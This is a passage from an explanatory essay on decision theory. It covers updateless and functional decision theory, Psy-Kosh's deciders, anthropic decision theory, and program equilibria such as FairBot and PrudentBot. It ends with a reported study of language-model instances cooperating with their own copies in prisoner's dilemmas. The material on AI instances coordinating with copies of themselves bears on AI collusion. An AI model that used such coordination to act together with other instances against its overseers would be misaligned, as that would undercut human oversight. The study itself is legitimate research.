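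LDT's recommendation depends on which people's decisions are linked. Suppose that 1,000 conscientious people run Ruth's procedure, and that 70% of them are conservative. If the procedure gives all of them the same answer about whether to vote, voting adds a net 400 votes for the conservative and lowers the liberal's chance of winning by about eight points. LDT then agrees with EDT that Ruth should stay at home. Yudkowsky's suggestion that the decision to vote at all belongs to a larger cohort than the choice of candidate allows for this case. But if the procedure takes the voter's preferred candidate as an input, it can give liberals and conservatives different answers. Ruth then decides only for the 300 liberals, whose votes raise their candidate's chance by about six points. Each liberal gets an expected benefit of $60 at a cost of $20, so LDT recommends that they vote.

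The second description fits Ruth better if she is asking which side her cohort would help, because the answer depends on whom she supports. The first fits people who vote because they think any election deserves an hour of their time, without considering who benefits. If conscientious people turn out together only because of a strict upbringing, Ruth may still count their votes as bad news under EDT, but under LDT she leaves them out and considers only whether about a hundred liberals are deciding as she does.

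## Copies who receive different instructions or information

Ruth's procedure could output "vote" for liberals and "stay at home" for conservatives because it took the voter's preferred candidate as an input. Exact copies of a program can also act differently if they receive different inputs. In the copies' prisoner's dilemma, each copy had only one possible input. Learning that input changed no probabilities, and a policy for a single possible input is just an act, so being updateless made no difference.

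When inputs can vary, UDT is distinctive because an agent following it chooses the acts for all possible inputs together and evaluates them using the probabilities it held before receiving any input. Wei Dai's problem of the labelled copies shows why choosing the acts together is useful. Psy-Kosh's problem of the deciders shows what happens when an agent keeps using the earlier probabilities, and why doing so is controversial.

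### Labelled copies who must choose differently

In a problem that Dai posed in 2010, an experimenter copies someone, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose A or B. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

Dai's first version of UDT, now known as UDT1, scores one act at a time for the input it has received. In McAllister's formulation, the score of act *a* for input *x* is

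Σ M(*x*, *a*, *E*) × U(*E*).

Here *E* is a complete history, including what the other copy does, and U(*E*) is its utility. M(*x*, *a*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the program responds to *x* with *a*. UDT1 is already updateless, because it does not discard the histories that *x* rules out.

The copy that sees "1" has to decide what choosing A would imply about the program's response to "2". If it thinks the two responses always match, A and B both score zero. If it thinks they always differ, A and B both lead to $10, so it may as well pick A. But the copy that sees "2" reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

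Dai's corrected version, UDT1.1, scores whole maps from inputs to acts. The score of map *f* is

Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*).

The program picks the best map before it looks at its input.

| Act on seeing "1" | Act on seeing "2" | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two maps tie for first place. Because the copies run the same program and neither has used its number yet, they break the tie in the same way, for example by taking the alphabetically first map. Copy 1 then chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

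Two people might manage this without any theory, since 1 naturally goes with A and 2 with B. But UDT1.1 can rely on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule only because both copies have the same code. If the players were different programs, labeled with a spade and a club, each might assign A to whichever suit came first on its own list. If the lists were in different orders, both programs might choose A.

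One objection to Dai's correction is that UDT1 could already succeed if it had suitable probabilities. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A. Copy 1 then scores A at $10 and B at zero, copy 2 does the reverse, and both predictions are correct. The reply is that whoever supplied these probabilities had already worked out the answer. A designer free to choose M could make UDT1 choose any act in any problem, including the worst one. McAllister notes that Dai did not explain how the program arrives at M.

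Defenders of UDT1 can answer by proposing general conditions on M. They might require M to be certain, correct, and still correct if someone changed one copy's act but not the other's. In Dai's game, the copies get their $10 under every M that meets these conditions. However, the conditions guarantee only a Nash equilibrium, in which neither copy would gain by changing its act alone, and some equilibria pay less than others. Suppose that "A for 1, B for 2" still pays each copy $10, but "B for 1, A for 2" pays only $1. If each copy expects the other to follow the $1 map, it does best to follow that map too, and M meets all the conditions. UDT1.1 compares the two maps directly and chooses the one that pays $10. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* accordingly likens UDT1 to a player who treats her choice as independent of her other selves' choices. The published formula for FDT also scores one output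 at a time, so it has the same problem.

Comparing every map takes an enormous amount of computation. A program that receives ten yes-or-no observations in turn, and chooses between two acts after each, has 2,046 possible situations to plan for and so 2 to the power of 2,046 maps to compare, a number with 616 digits. UDT1.1 defines the best policy, but nobody could run it as written except on very small problems.

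### Copies without labels

If the experimenter doesn't number the copies, they have identical inputs, so deterministic copies always choose the same letter and get nothing. They can do better only by randomising. If each copy tosses its own coin, they choose differently half the time, and each can expect $5. Any other probability of choosing A gives a lower expected payoff, so not being numbered costs each copy $5 on average.

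Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, in which a sponsor pays only if exactly one of twenty people sends a telegram, is a larger problem of this kind. If each sends one with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one arrives is

20 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^19.

The chance that exactly one player sends a telegram is highest when each sends with probability *p* = 1/20, where it equals 0.95^19, or about 38%. The chance that nobody sends one is then about 36%, and the chance that two or more do is about 26%. If each player tossed a coin instead, so that *p* = 1/2, the chance of a single telegram would be about 1 in 52,000. If the players were numbered from 1 to 20, they could adopt the policy that only player 1 sends, and player 1 would be certain to win.

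Randomising fits easily into UDT1.1. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we can represent a random policy as a fixed one by letting the agent observe a source of randomness before it chooses. In the Platonia dilemma, the observation is the roll of a twenty-sided die, and the best maps send a telegram on exactly one of its faces. The roll works like a number that each player gives herself, except that several players may get the same one. The players don't need to agree on a face, because their rolls are independent.

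A player who rolls the wrong number might then want to act on that information. If the other nineteen follow their dice, her telegram would win with probability 0.38, while staying silent wins her nothing. Sending weakly dominates not sending, so a causal player sends, and if all twenty reason this way, nobody wins. An evidential player sees no gain in sending, because it would be evidence that the others are ignoring their dice too. An updateless player chose her mapping from die faces to actions before she rolled, and a mapping that sends on every face wins nothing if all twenty players use it.

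In some problems, unlabelled copies do best by all choosing the same act. Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, describes two copies, A and B, neither of whom knows which one it is. If A chooses option 1, they win a good television, and otherwise a worse one. If B chooses option 1, they win a stereo, and otherwise a good television. They prefer either television to the stereo, but would most like the good television and the stereo together. A copy that considers only the prize its own choice would bring, with an even chance of being A or B, picks option 2, so they end up with two televisions.

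Dai's solution was to treat the copies as players in a game in which choosing option 1 together is a Nash equilibrium. Dai rejected the simpler idea that each copy should consider itself to be both copies, because that would mean cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma between players who have forgotten which of them they are. Seven years later, Dai proposed UDT, under which copies in that position cooperate.

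### Psy-Kosh's deciders

Psy-Kosh, a contributor to LessWrong, devised a problem in which players with the same goal learn only ordinary facts. Ten people who want a charity to receive as much as possible go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. The organiser then randomly picks one of them to be a decider if the coin lands heads, or nine if it lands tails. Each person learns whether she is a decider but not how many others are, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". If they all say "yea", the charity gets $100 after heads and $1,000 after tails. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

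Before the coin toss, the policy of saying "yea" is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, so the group should plan to say "nay". Suppose one member then learns that she is a decider. The chance of this was 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, so she should now be 90% sure of tails. If she expects the other deciders to answer as she does, "yea" is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. Every decider therefore seems to have a good reason to abandon the plan.

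| What a participant knows | All deciders say "yea" | All deciders say "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $550 | $700 |
| She is a decider | $910 | $700 |
| She is not a decider | $190 | $700 |

Each figure is correct. A participant has an even chance of becoming a decider, so the overall expectation is the average of $910 and $190, which is $550. EDT recommends "yea" to a decider who updates and is sure the others will match her. A group of such people raises $550 on average, although all of them would have preferred the $700. UDT recommends "nay".

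Under CDT, a decider's best answer depends on what she expects the others to say. If she expects them to say "nay", she keeps to the plan and says "nay" too, since she expects that to raise $700. She expects "yea" to raise only $10, because it would raise money only if the coin had landed heads and she were the sole decider. If she expects the others to say "yea", she joins them, since she then expects "yea" to raise $910 and "nay" to raise $70. If she is sure that the others will agree but not on which answer, she says "yea" when she thinks that answer at least 45% likely. An updateless participant who knew that the others would all say "yea" should also say "yea", because the recommendation to say "nay" assumes that she is choosing a policy for everyone.

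### Finding the mistake

Suppose that different groups play a thousand rounds, that all their deciders say "yea", and that the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The charity receives $550,000, whereas it would have received $700,000 if they had all said "nay". If a researcher then asks each decider how much her round raised, 4,500 answer $1,000 and 500 answer $100, for an average of $910. This average is higher than the $550 average per round because nine people report each $1,000 donation and only one reports each $100 donation. Since the participants care about the charity, the average per round seems to be the one that matters.

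The LessWrong discussion *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* proposes several ways to correct the decider's calculation. One is to divide responsibility among the deciders, so that each of nine counts only a ninth of the donation. "Yea" then scores 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and "nay" scores 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. This restores the original ranking because dividing by nine cancels the ninefold greater chance of becoming a decider after tails. But these scores are no longer the amounts she expects the charity to receive, and the rule needs some justification beyond giving the desired answer.

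Another proposal treats the deciders as a single collective. The organiser always tells somebody that she is a decider, so the collective learns nothing from the announcement and should still consider heads and tails equally likely. This explains why the group's plan should not change, but it does not show that the individual who has to answer is wrong to be 90% sure of tails.

Updating does help in a variation from the same discussion. The organiser gives each decider a rock, and an outsider opens one door at random before choosing for everyone. If she finds a rock, she should say "yea", which is worth $910 on average. Otherwise she should say "nay". This policy averages 0.5 × $910 + 0.5 × $700 = $805, compared with $700 for always saying "nay". UDT also recommends it, since UDT1.1 allows an act to depend on what the chooser sees. If a host who knows where the rocks are opens the door instead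 and always reveals one, the outsider learns nothing from seeing it and should say "nay". The ten participants are in a similar position, because only people with rocks answer.

*Zero-sum conversion* introduces an imaginary opponent who loses whatever the charity gains. This opponent gives the coin toss even odds, so "yea" is worth −$550 to them and "nay" is worth −$700. The participants should choose the opponent's larger loss and say "nay". The trick makes the calculation easier but doesn't explain why the opponent's probabilities are the right ones. An opponent who had opened a random door and found a rock would value "yea" at −$910.

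### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Similar puzzles arise in anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people can infer from their own existence. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person created this way reasons as if she were a random member of the people who actually exist, and assigns tails a probability of 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if she were a random member of all the people who might have existed, and assigns tails a probability of 2/3.

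Armstrong (2011) proposed a theory for choosing in such cases without first settling the probability. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) explains that the probability alone does not determine what she should do, which also depends on whether she takes account of her copy's identical decision and whether she cares how her copy fares. Anthropic decision theory therefore uses only the probabilities an outsider would assign, the agent's utility function and the fact that identical copies decide alike.

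Suppose each person the machine creates can pay *x* dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If they want to maximise total winnings, buying is worth 0.5 × (−*x*) + 0.5 × 2 × (1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*, so they should pay up to 67 cents. If they want to maximise average winnings per person, buying is worth 0.5 − *x*, so they should pay up to 50 cents. These limits match the two disputed probabilities, but they differ only because the buyers have different goals.

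Someone can also go wrong by counting the second person twice. If she thinks tails has a probability of 2/3 and also includes her copy's ticket in the total, she will pay up to 80 cents. At 75 cents, the policy of buying loses 12.5 cents on average. Psy-Kosh's decider makes the same mistake when she raises her probability of tails based on the number of deciders and then credits herself with everything they do together.

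Her aims matter as well. Suppose the participants are selfish and the organiser pays each decider the same sums personally. Before the coin toss, "yea" is worth 0.45 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $100 = $455 to each participant, and "nay" is worth 0.5 × $700 = $350. The best policy is now "yea", which is also what a decider would choose after updating. The conflict disappears because nine deciders now receive nine separate payments instead of jointly causing a single donation.

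Psy-Kosh's participants are not copies, so they need some other reason to expect the same answer from one another. Armstrong suggests "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how one's own decision relates to other people's that come true if everyone holds them. If all ten believe that the deciders will answer alike, and therefore compare $550 with $700, they will all say "nay" and the belief will be correct. It would also be correct if they all compared $910 with $700 and said "yea". The linking explains why they can expect the same answer from one another, but they prefer "nay" because they use the earlier probabilities. Armstrong calls the theory the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. He recommends it for the gains it makes possible, but does not claim that it is the ideal theory of choice.

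### Why follow the earlier policy?

A decider who says "nay" lowers the expected donation from $910 to $700, a loss of $210. If she had not been a decider and the others had followed the same policy, the expected donation would have been $510 higher than if they had said "yea". She was equally likely beforehand to be a decider or not, so the policy of saying "nay" raised the expected donation by $150 before she learned her role. But she now knows that she is a decider, which is the case in which the policy lowers the expected donation.

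One argument for keeping to the policy is that she would have bound herself to it if she could. The ten participants can foresee that deciders who update may switch to "yea", and they would give up as much as $150 of the donation to prevent it. Armstrong assumes that an agent can make such commitments by leaving money in escrow, rewriting her decision procedure or simply resolving to be consistent. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* applies the argument to the design of AI systems. A system that can modify itself, and expects to face problems like these, will replace a theory that serves it badly, so its designers might as well start with one it would keep.

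This shows that it is useful to be someone who follows the earlier policy, but not that a person who never bound herself should follow it now. Schwarz discusses the principle that if someone could rationally choose a plan, she could also rationally carry it out at every step. An attractive form of CDT violates this principle in a variant of Newcomb's problem. In Psy-Kosh's problem, though, a causal decider can rationally carry out the plan as long as she trusts the others to say "nay". An evidential decider would abandon the plan because she expects all the others to switch with her.

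The counterfactual mugging is a harder case for anyone who updates. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the chooser for $10. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the chooser $100, provided it predicts that the chooser would have handed over the $10 after tails. A policy of paying earns 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. But a chooser who hears the request knows that the coin landed tails, so paying can no longer earn her anything. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, and UDT recommends paying. Psy-Kosh's decider still gives heads some probability, whereas here the chooser pays entirely for the sake of something that didn't happen. Schwarz makes the same kind of objection to leaving $1,000 beside a box that is visibly full.

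*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that we should not reject a way of forming beliefs just because it combines badly with a theory of choice. If learning that she is a decider gives someone good evidence of tails, she should be 90% sure of tails whatever this leads her to do. A defender of UDT can accept this, bet on tails at those odds if only her own money is at stake, and still say "nay", because the best policy may include both. But she denies that a chooser should always weigh acts by her current beliefs. Under UDT, she uses an observation to identify which part of the policy applies to her, and the possibilities it rules out still count in choosing the policy.

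A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that agents who foresee disagreements with their future selves will make those selves updateless. If so, most agents in the universe may be descended from ones that did this. That would be a reason to expect updateless agents, but it would not give an agent that still updates a reason to pay the $10. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the advice is easier to accept as a form of cooperation with one's past self. On that reading, a decider says "nay" for something like the reason people keep promises after they have already received the benefit. Someone who feels no loyalty to their past self could fully understand the calculation and still say "yea".

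A further, practical objection is that the earlier self knew less. This hardly matters in Psy-Kosh's problem, because the participants know the rules and the odds from the start. In the pill vote, however, the best policy depended on the starting probabilities, and an agent that never revises bad ones can keep acting on a mistake. UDT1.1 avoids this only if the original policy already specifies how to respond to every surprise. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* notes that the theory therefore assumes an enormous amount of information about the world at the outset and does not explain where it comes from. A person who learns something she had never considered has no earlier policy for it, so she can only ask what she would have planned if she had thought of it, and she has to answer using what she knows now.

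## Programs that read each other's code

Copies can cooperate because they run the same program. Two programs with different code can also cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's code. Suppose two selfish programmers each submit a program to play for them. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". As in the game between copies, each programmer gets 1 if both programs cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one program defects, its programmer gets 2 and the other programmer gets −1.

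The programmers also play a game in which each chooses a program. If neither could do better by submitting a different program, their pair is a program equilibrium. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, credits this concept to Moshe Tennenholtz. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, but so are some pairs that cooperate.

### Recognising an exact copy

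The simplest such program compares the other's source code with its own and cooperates only if they match character for character. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 1 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a programmer who submits a different one against it gets at most 0. A pair of CliqueBots is therefore an equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

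However, as Critch points out, if one programmer adds a comment to the code, the two versions defect against each other, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each invented a CliqueBot in the 1980s, Howard in BASIC and McAfee in the notation of mathematical logic. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that these two programs would have defected against each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable variants, but would have to think of every program worth cooperating with.

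### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with it, whatever that program's code looks like. It cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so they can use these axioms to prove statements about what programs do and about what is provable.

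FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because it finds a short proof that CooperateBot will cooperate. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot finds no such proof for DefectBot, which always defects, so it defects too. Under the same assumption, FairBot is unexploitable.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each seems to be waiting for the other to commit first. Vladimir Slepnev first proved it, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, all of them at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

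Löb's theorem says that Peano arithmetic proves the claim "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it also proves S itself. This may be surprising, because anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic will accept the claim for every statement S.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose that L is provable. Its proof can be checked from the axioms, so the axioms prove that L is provable. They also prove L, which states that S is true if L is provable, so they prove S. By assumption, the axioms prove that S is true if it is provable, so S is true. Therefore, if L is provable, then S is true, which is what L states. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves L, and therefore S.

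To apply the theorem, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If B is provable, the first FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true. Likewise, if A is provable, B is true.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
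4. Peano arithmetic can prove step 3, because it follows from the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the FairBots to have the same code. They can use different programming languages, or even different axioms, provided that both sets of axioms can prove every theorem of some common system strong enough for the argument.

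Mutual defection would also be consistent with the two programs' rules, but FairBot's code responds to proofs of cooperation, not proofs of defection. CupodBot reverses this, cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with the two acts exchanged, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that when CupodBot meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length, CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite acts, and since FairBot is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects.

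### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 1 against CooperateBot, although it could get 2 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this loss by adding a second condition. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. FairBot meets the second condition, but CooperateBot does not.

To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. Peano arithmetic can't prove this alone, because if its axioms were inconsistent, they would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Kurt Gödel showed that these axioms can't prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore adds an axiom for this check, stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, PrudentBot would defect even against itself.

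The table shows the payoff to the program in each row.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column. Barasz and colleagues defend its defection against CooperateBot with the example of someone who has a cold. The virus could have mutated and made her sicker, but it didn't. Nobody thinks she should repay it by infecting her friends, because the virus does not act on predictions of what she will do.

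No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 1 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot earn 0.

### Correlation and reciprocity

Paul Christiano, who helped develop these programs, distinguishes two reasons for a selfish player to cooperate. The first is correlation, where her choice tends to match the other player's because they decide in similar ways. The second is reciprocity, where the other player acts on a belief about her choice, and that belief tends to match what she chooses.

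Copies in separate rooms rely on correlation, whereas FairBots rely on reciprocity. A copy would still cooperate if an engineer secretly replaced the other copy with DefectBot, but a FairBot in the same position would read the new code, find no proof of cooperation and defect.

An evidential player can count both when she checks whether her cooperation raises the probability of the other player's cooperation by more than one half. Between programs that read each other's code, reciprocity alone can raise that probability from 0 to 1. People predict one another much less reliably, so Alice and Sue would gain little from reciprocity.

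FairBot's success supports logical decision theorists' claim that selfish players can have good reason to cooperate in a single round without causal influence between their final acts. FairBot also avoids the problem of measuring how closely two players' procedures match, since each FairBot only needs a proof of what the other does. But FairBot is a fixed rule that never compares payoffs, so its success does not show that a player who follows FDT would behave the same way.

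A causal decision theorist can also submit FairBot, because the code she submits affects what the other program does. She disagrees with the functional theorist only about the act itself. Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, so causal reasoning implies that each program would gain 1 by printing "defect". Critch answers that this outcome is incoherent, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The causal theorist can reply, as she did about the copies, that she is supposing a change to one printout, not to the program.

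### Several equilibria

Letting the programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't rule out mutual defection. Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, as are two CliqueBots, two FairBots or two PrudentBots. Some equilibria also give the players unequal payoffs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites a general result that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets more than the other could limit her to. In this game, that means any outcome that gives both players more than 0. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates three quarters of the time, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 1.25. Two programmers who aim for different equilibria may both get 0, for example if one submits CliqueBot and the other FairBot.

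Duclaux and colleagues simulated which equilibrium a population would reach if programs that earned more than average became more common. They used eight programs, including a FairBot with limited proofs, and 1,000 random starting populations. All 1,000 reached full cooperation, and FairBot survived in every one. When the researchers added a program that defects only against FairBot and another that defects only against CupodBot, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation. These results favor cooperation but depend on which programs are available.

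They also assume that searching for proofs doesn't lower a programmer's payoff. Suppose instead that running FairBot lowers it by 0.01 and running PrudentBot, which has an extra condition to check, lowers it by 0.02. Against FairBot, a programmer then does better with CooperateBot, which earns 1 instead of 0.99, so two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium. But if everyone submits CooperateBot, DefectBot does best. Cooperation can still survive in a mixture of 98.5% FairBot, 1% CooperateBot and 0.5% PrudentBot, where all three programs average 0.99 and DefectBot would average 0.02.

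### Limited proofs and simulations

The original FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. Critch's version considers only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and showed that two of these FairBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. The result also covers programs with different code and different limits, as long as each cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how large *k* must be as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have since produced a computer-checked proof that the limited FairBot cooperates with itself, but they consider the search impractical to run.

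PrudentBot is harder to limit in this way because it has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof of up to *k* characters fails, and that proof may itself need more than *k* characters. Duclaux and colleagues show that if all the programs share one limit, whether PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself depends on an unsolved question about the length of such proofs. If the proofs are too long, PrudentBot defects in both cases.

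A program can avoid proofs by simulating its opponent. But if two programs simulate each other, each simulation starts another and neither program ever answers. Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, some simulation in the chain eventually cooperates without starting another, and every program above it copies that choice. If the probability is 1%, the chain averages 100 runs. The program is slightly exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time, which earns DefectBot only 0.02 on average. The method works less well with three players, because each simulation usually starts two more and the computation may never finish.

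### One number instead of source code

Players can often learn something about each other without seeing everything, but Duclaux and colleagues show that some of this partial information doesn't help them cooperate. If each player could always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, programs can sustain only the equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

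Duclaux and colleagues also gave their eight programs imperfect signals about which program they faced. In one set of simulations, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed to know exactly which program they faced in order to cooperate.

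*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, replaces the source code with a single number that measures how different the two players' policies are. A trusted mediator might supply this number. In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the difference she observes is no greater than that. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each player and uniformly from 0 to 1.

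If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. Suppose one of them lowers hers to 0.9 so that she can defect more often. The gap between their thresholds is then 0.1, so she defects when her noise is above 0.8, which is 20% of the time. The other player defects when his noise is above 0.9, which is 10% of the time. If defecting gains her 1 and his cooperation is worth 3 to her, she gains 0.2 and loses 0.3 on average, so she should keep her threshold at 1. With the payoffs used for the copies, his cooperation is worth only 2 to her, and she breaks even.

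This cooperation depends on similarity, but it still works by reciprocity, because a player who changes her policy also changes what the other player observes. In a *b*-similarity equilibrium, by contrast, a player assumes a fixed probability that the others will switch with her.

Even if players see only one number measuring how different their policies are, a suitable measure can sustain every outcome that gives each player a higher payoff than the other could hold her to, just as full access to source code can. Such a measure may be contrived and favor one player. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under more natural conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium of a symmetric game like the prisoner's dilemma gives both players the same payoff. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however, and when Oesterheld and colleagues trained two initially random policies to do as well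 as possible against each other, the policies usually learned to defect. The policies reached partial cooperation when they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies.

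## Language models playing against their own copies

Unlike FairBot and PrudentBot, a language model does not follow a short rule that anyone can read. It uses billions of fixed numbers, called weights, to calculate how probable each possible next word is, given its prompt and what it has written so far. Many instances of one model can run at once with the same weights. Two instances that receive the same prompt resemble the copies in the thought experiment more closely than any two people do.

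Two instances of the same model are still not exact copies. A model that always wrote the most probable word would give the same answer every time, but developers usually make it pick words at random, in proportion to their probabilities. The instances soon write different things, and by the time they choose, each is responding to its own reasoning as well as to the prompt. They share a probability of cooperating, *q*, but each instance's choice is a separate draw. If *q* is 0.9, their choices match 82% of the time.

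Suppose they play with the payoffs used for the copies. Under EDT, an instance that knows *q* should defect, because its own draw is no evidence about the other's. An instance that does not know *q* is in Alice's position, and should cooperate only if it thinks *q* is close to 0 or 1 but doesn't know which. Under FDT, the instance compares the values of *q* that the shared procedure might produce. Each instance's expected payoff is *q*² × 1 + *q*(1 − *q*) × (2 − 1) = *q*, so the best procedure always cooperates.

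Different prompts make the copies even less alike. Kundu and colleagues point out that two exact copies would need the same model, weight rounding, surrounding software and instructions. Instances that negotiate with each other will often work for different users. If one user asks for a fair deal and the other for the highest profit, the same weights may produce very different probabilities of cooperating.

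### Nine models and a similarity score

In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues reported how nine models play a prisoner's dilemma when the prompt includes a similarity score. Their payoffs are one higher than those used for the copies, so mutual cooperation earns 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. The researchers asked each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was, for example, 60% similar to its own. They explained that this meant the two reason similarly about the same strategic problem, and that the other agent also sees this information. They collected ten answers from each model at each score from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points.

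| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | none at 0%, always from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | none at any score |
| GPT-4o | mixes both acts at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

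When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers chose models partly for their low cost, so the results for GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 may not hold for larger models from the same developers.

The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation was selfish. A separate model checked the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. It found that individual gain was an important consideration at every score, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers.

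However, a similarity score such as 60% has no single meaning, and the models interpreted it differently. At a score of 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated in one answer that cooperating had an expected payoff of 1.6 and defecting 1.4. It assumed that the other player would make the same choice with 80% probability and otherwise the opposite one. Under that assumption, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only above 75%. Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave answers that assumed the other player either copies the model or acts independently, which puts the threshold at 50%, as in a *b*-similarity equilibrium. When the researchers let Gemini reason at greater length, it switched sharply between defecting and cooperating at about 50%.

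The models also responded sensibly to changes in the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by three or ten rightly made no real difference. When the researchers made the other player's cooperation much more valuable, the score above which an expected-value calculation favours cooperating fell to 20% or less. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%.

GPT 5.4 mini gave the dominance argument even at 100%, and added that another player who reasons the same way will defect too. One of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers at 100% made the same argument, which may explain why Haiku's cooperation fell sharply at the highest scores. A partial match led Haiku to calculate an expected payoff in some answers, whereas a perfect match made it easy to predict that both players would choose the dominant act, defection. But a perfect match is equally consistent with both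 players cooperating.

Other changes had effects that are harder to defend. The researchers replaced the similarity scores with equivalent difference scores, so that 80% similar became 20% different. Gemini's choices hardly changed, but Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. As with the pills and the blender, a change of wording should matter only if it changes what a player expects of the others.

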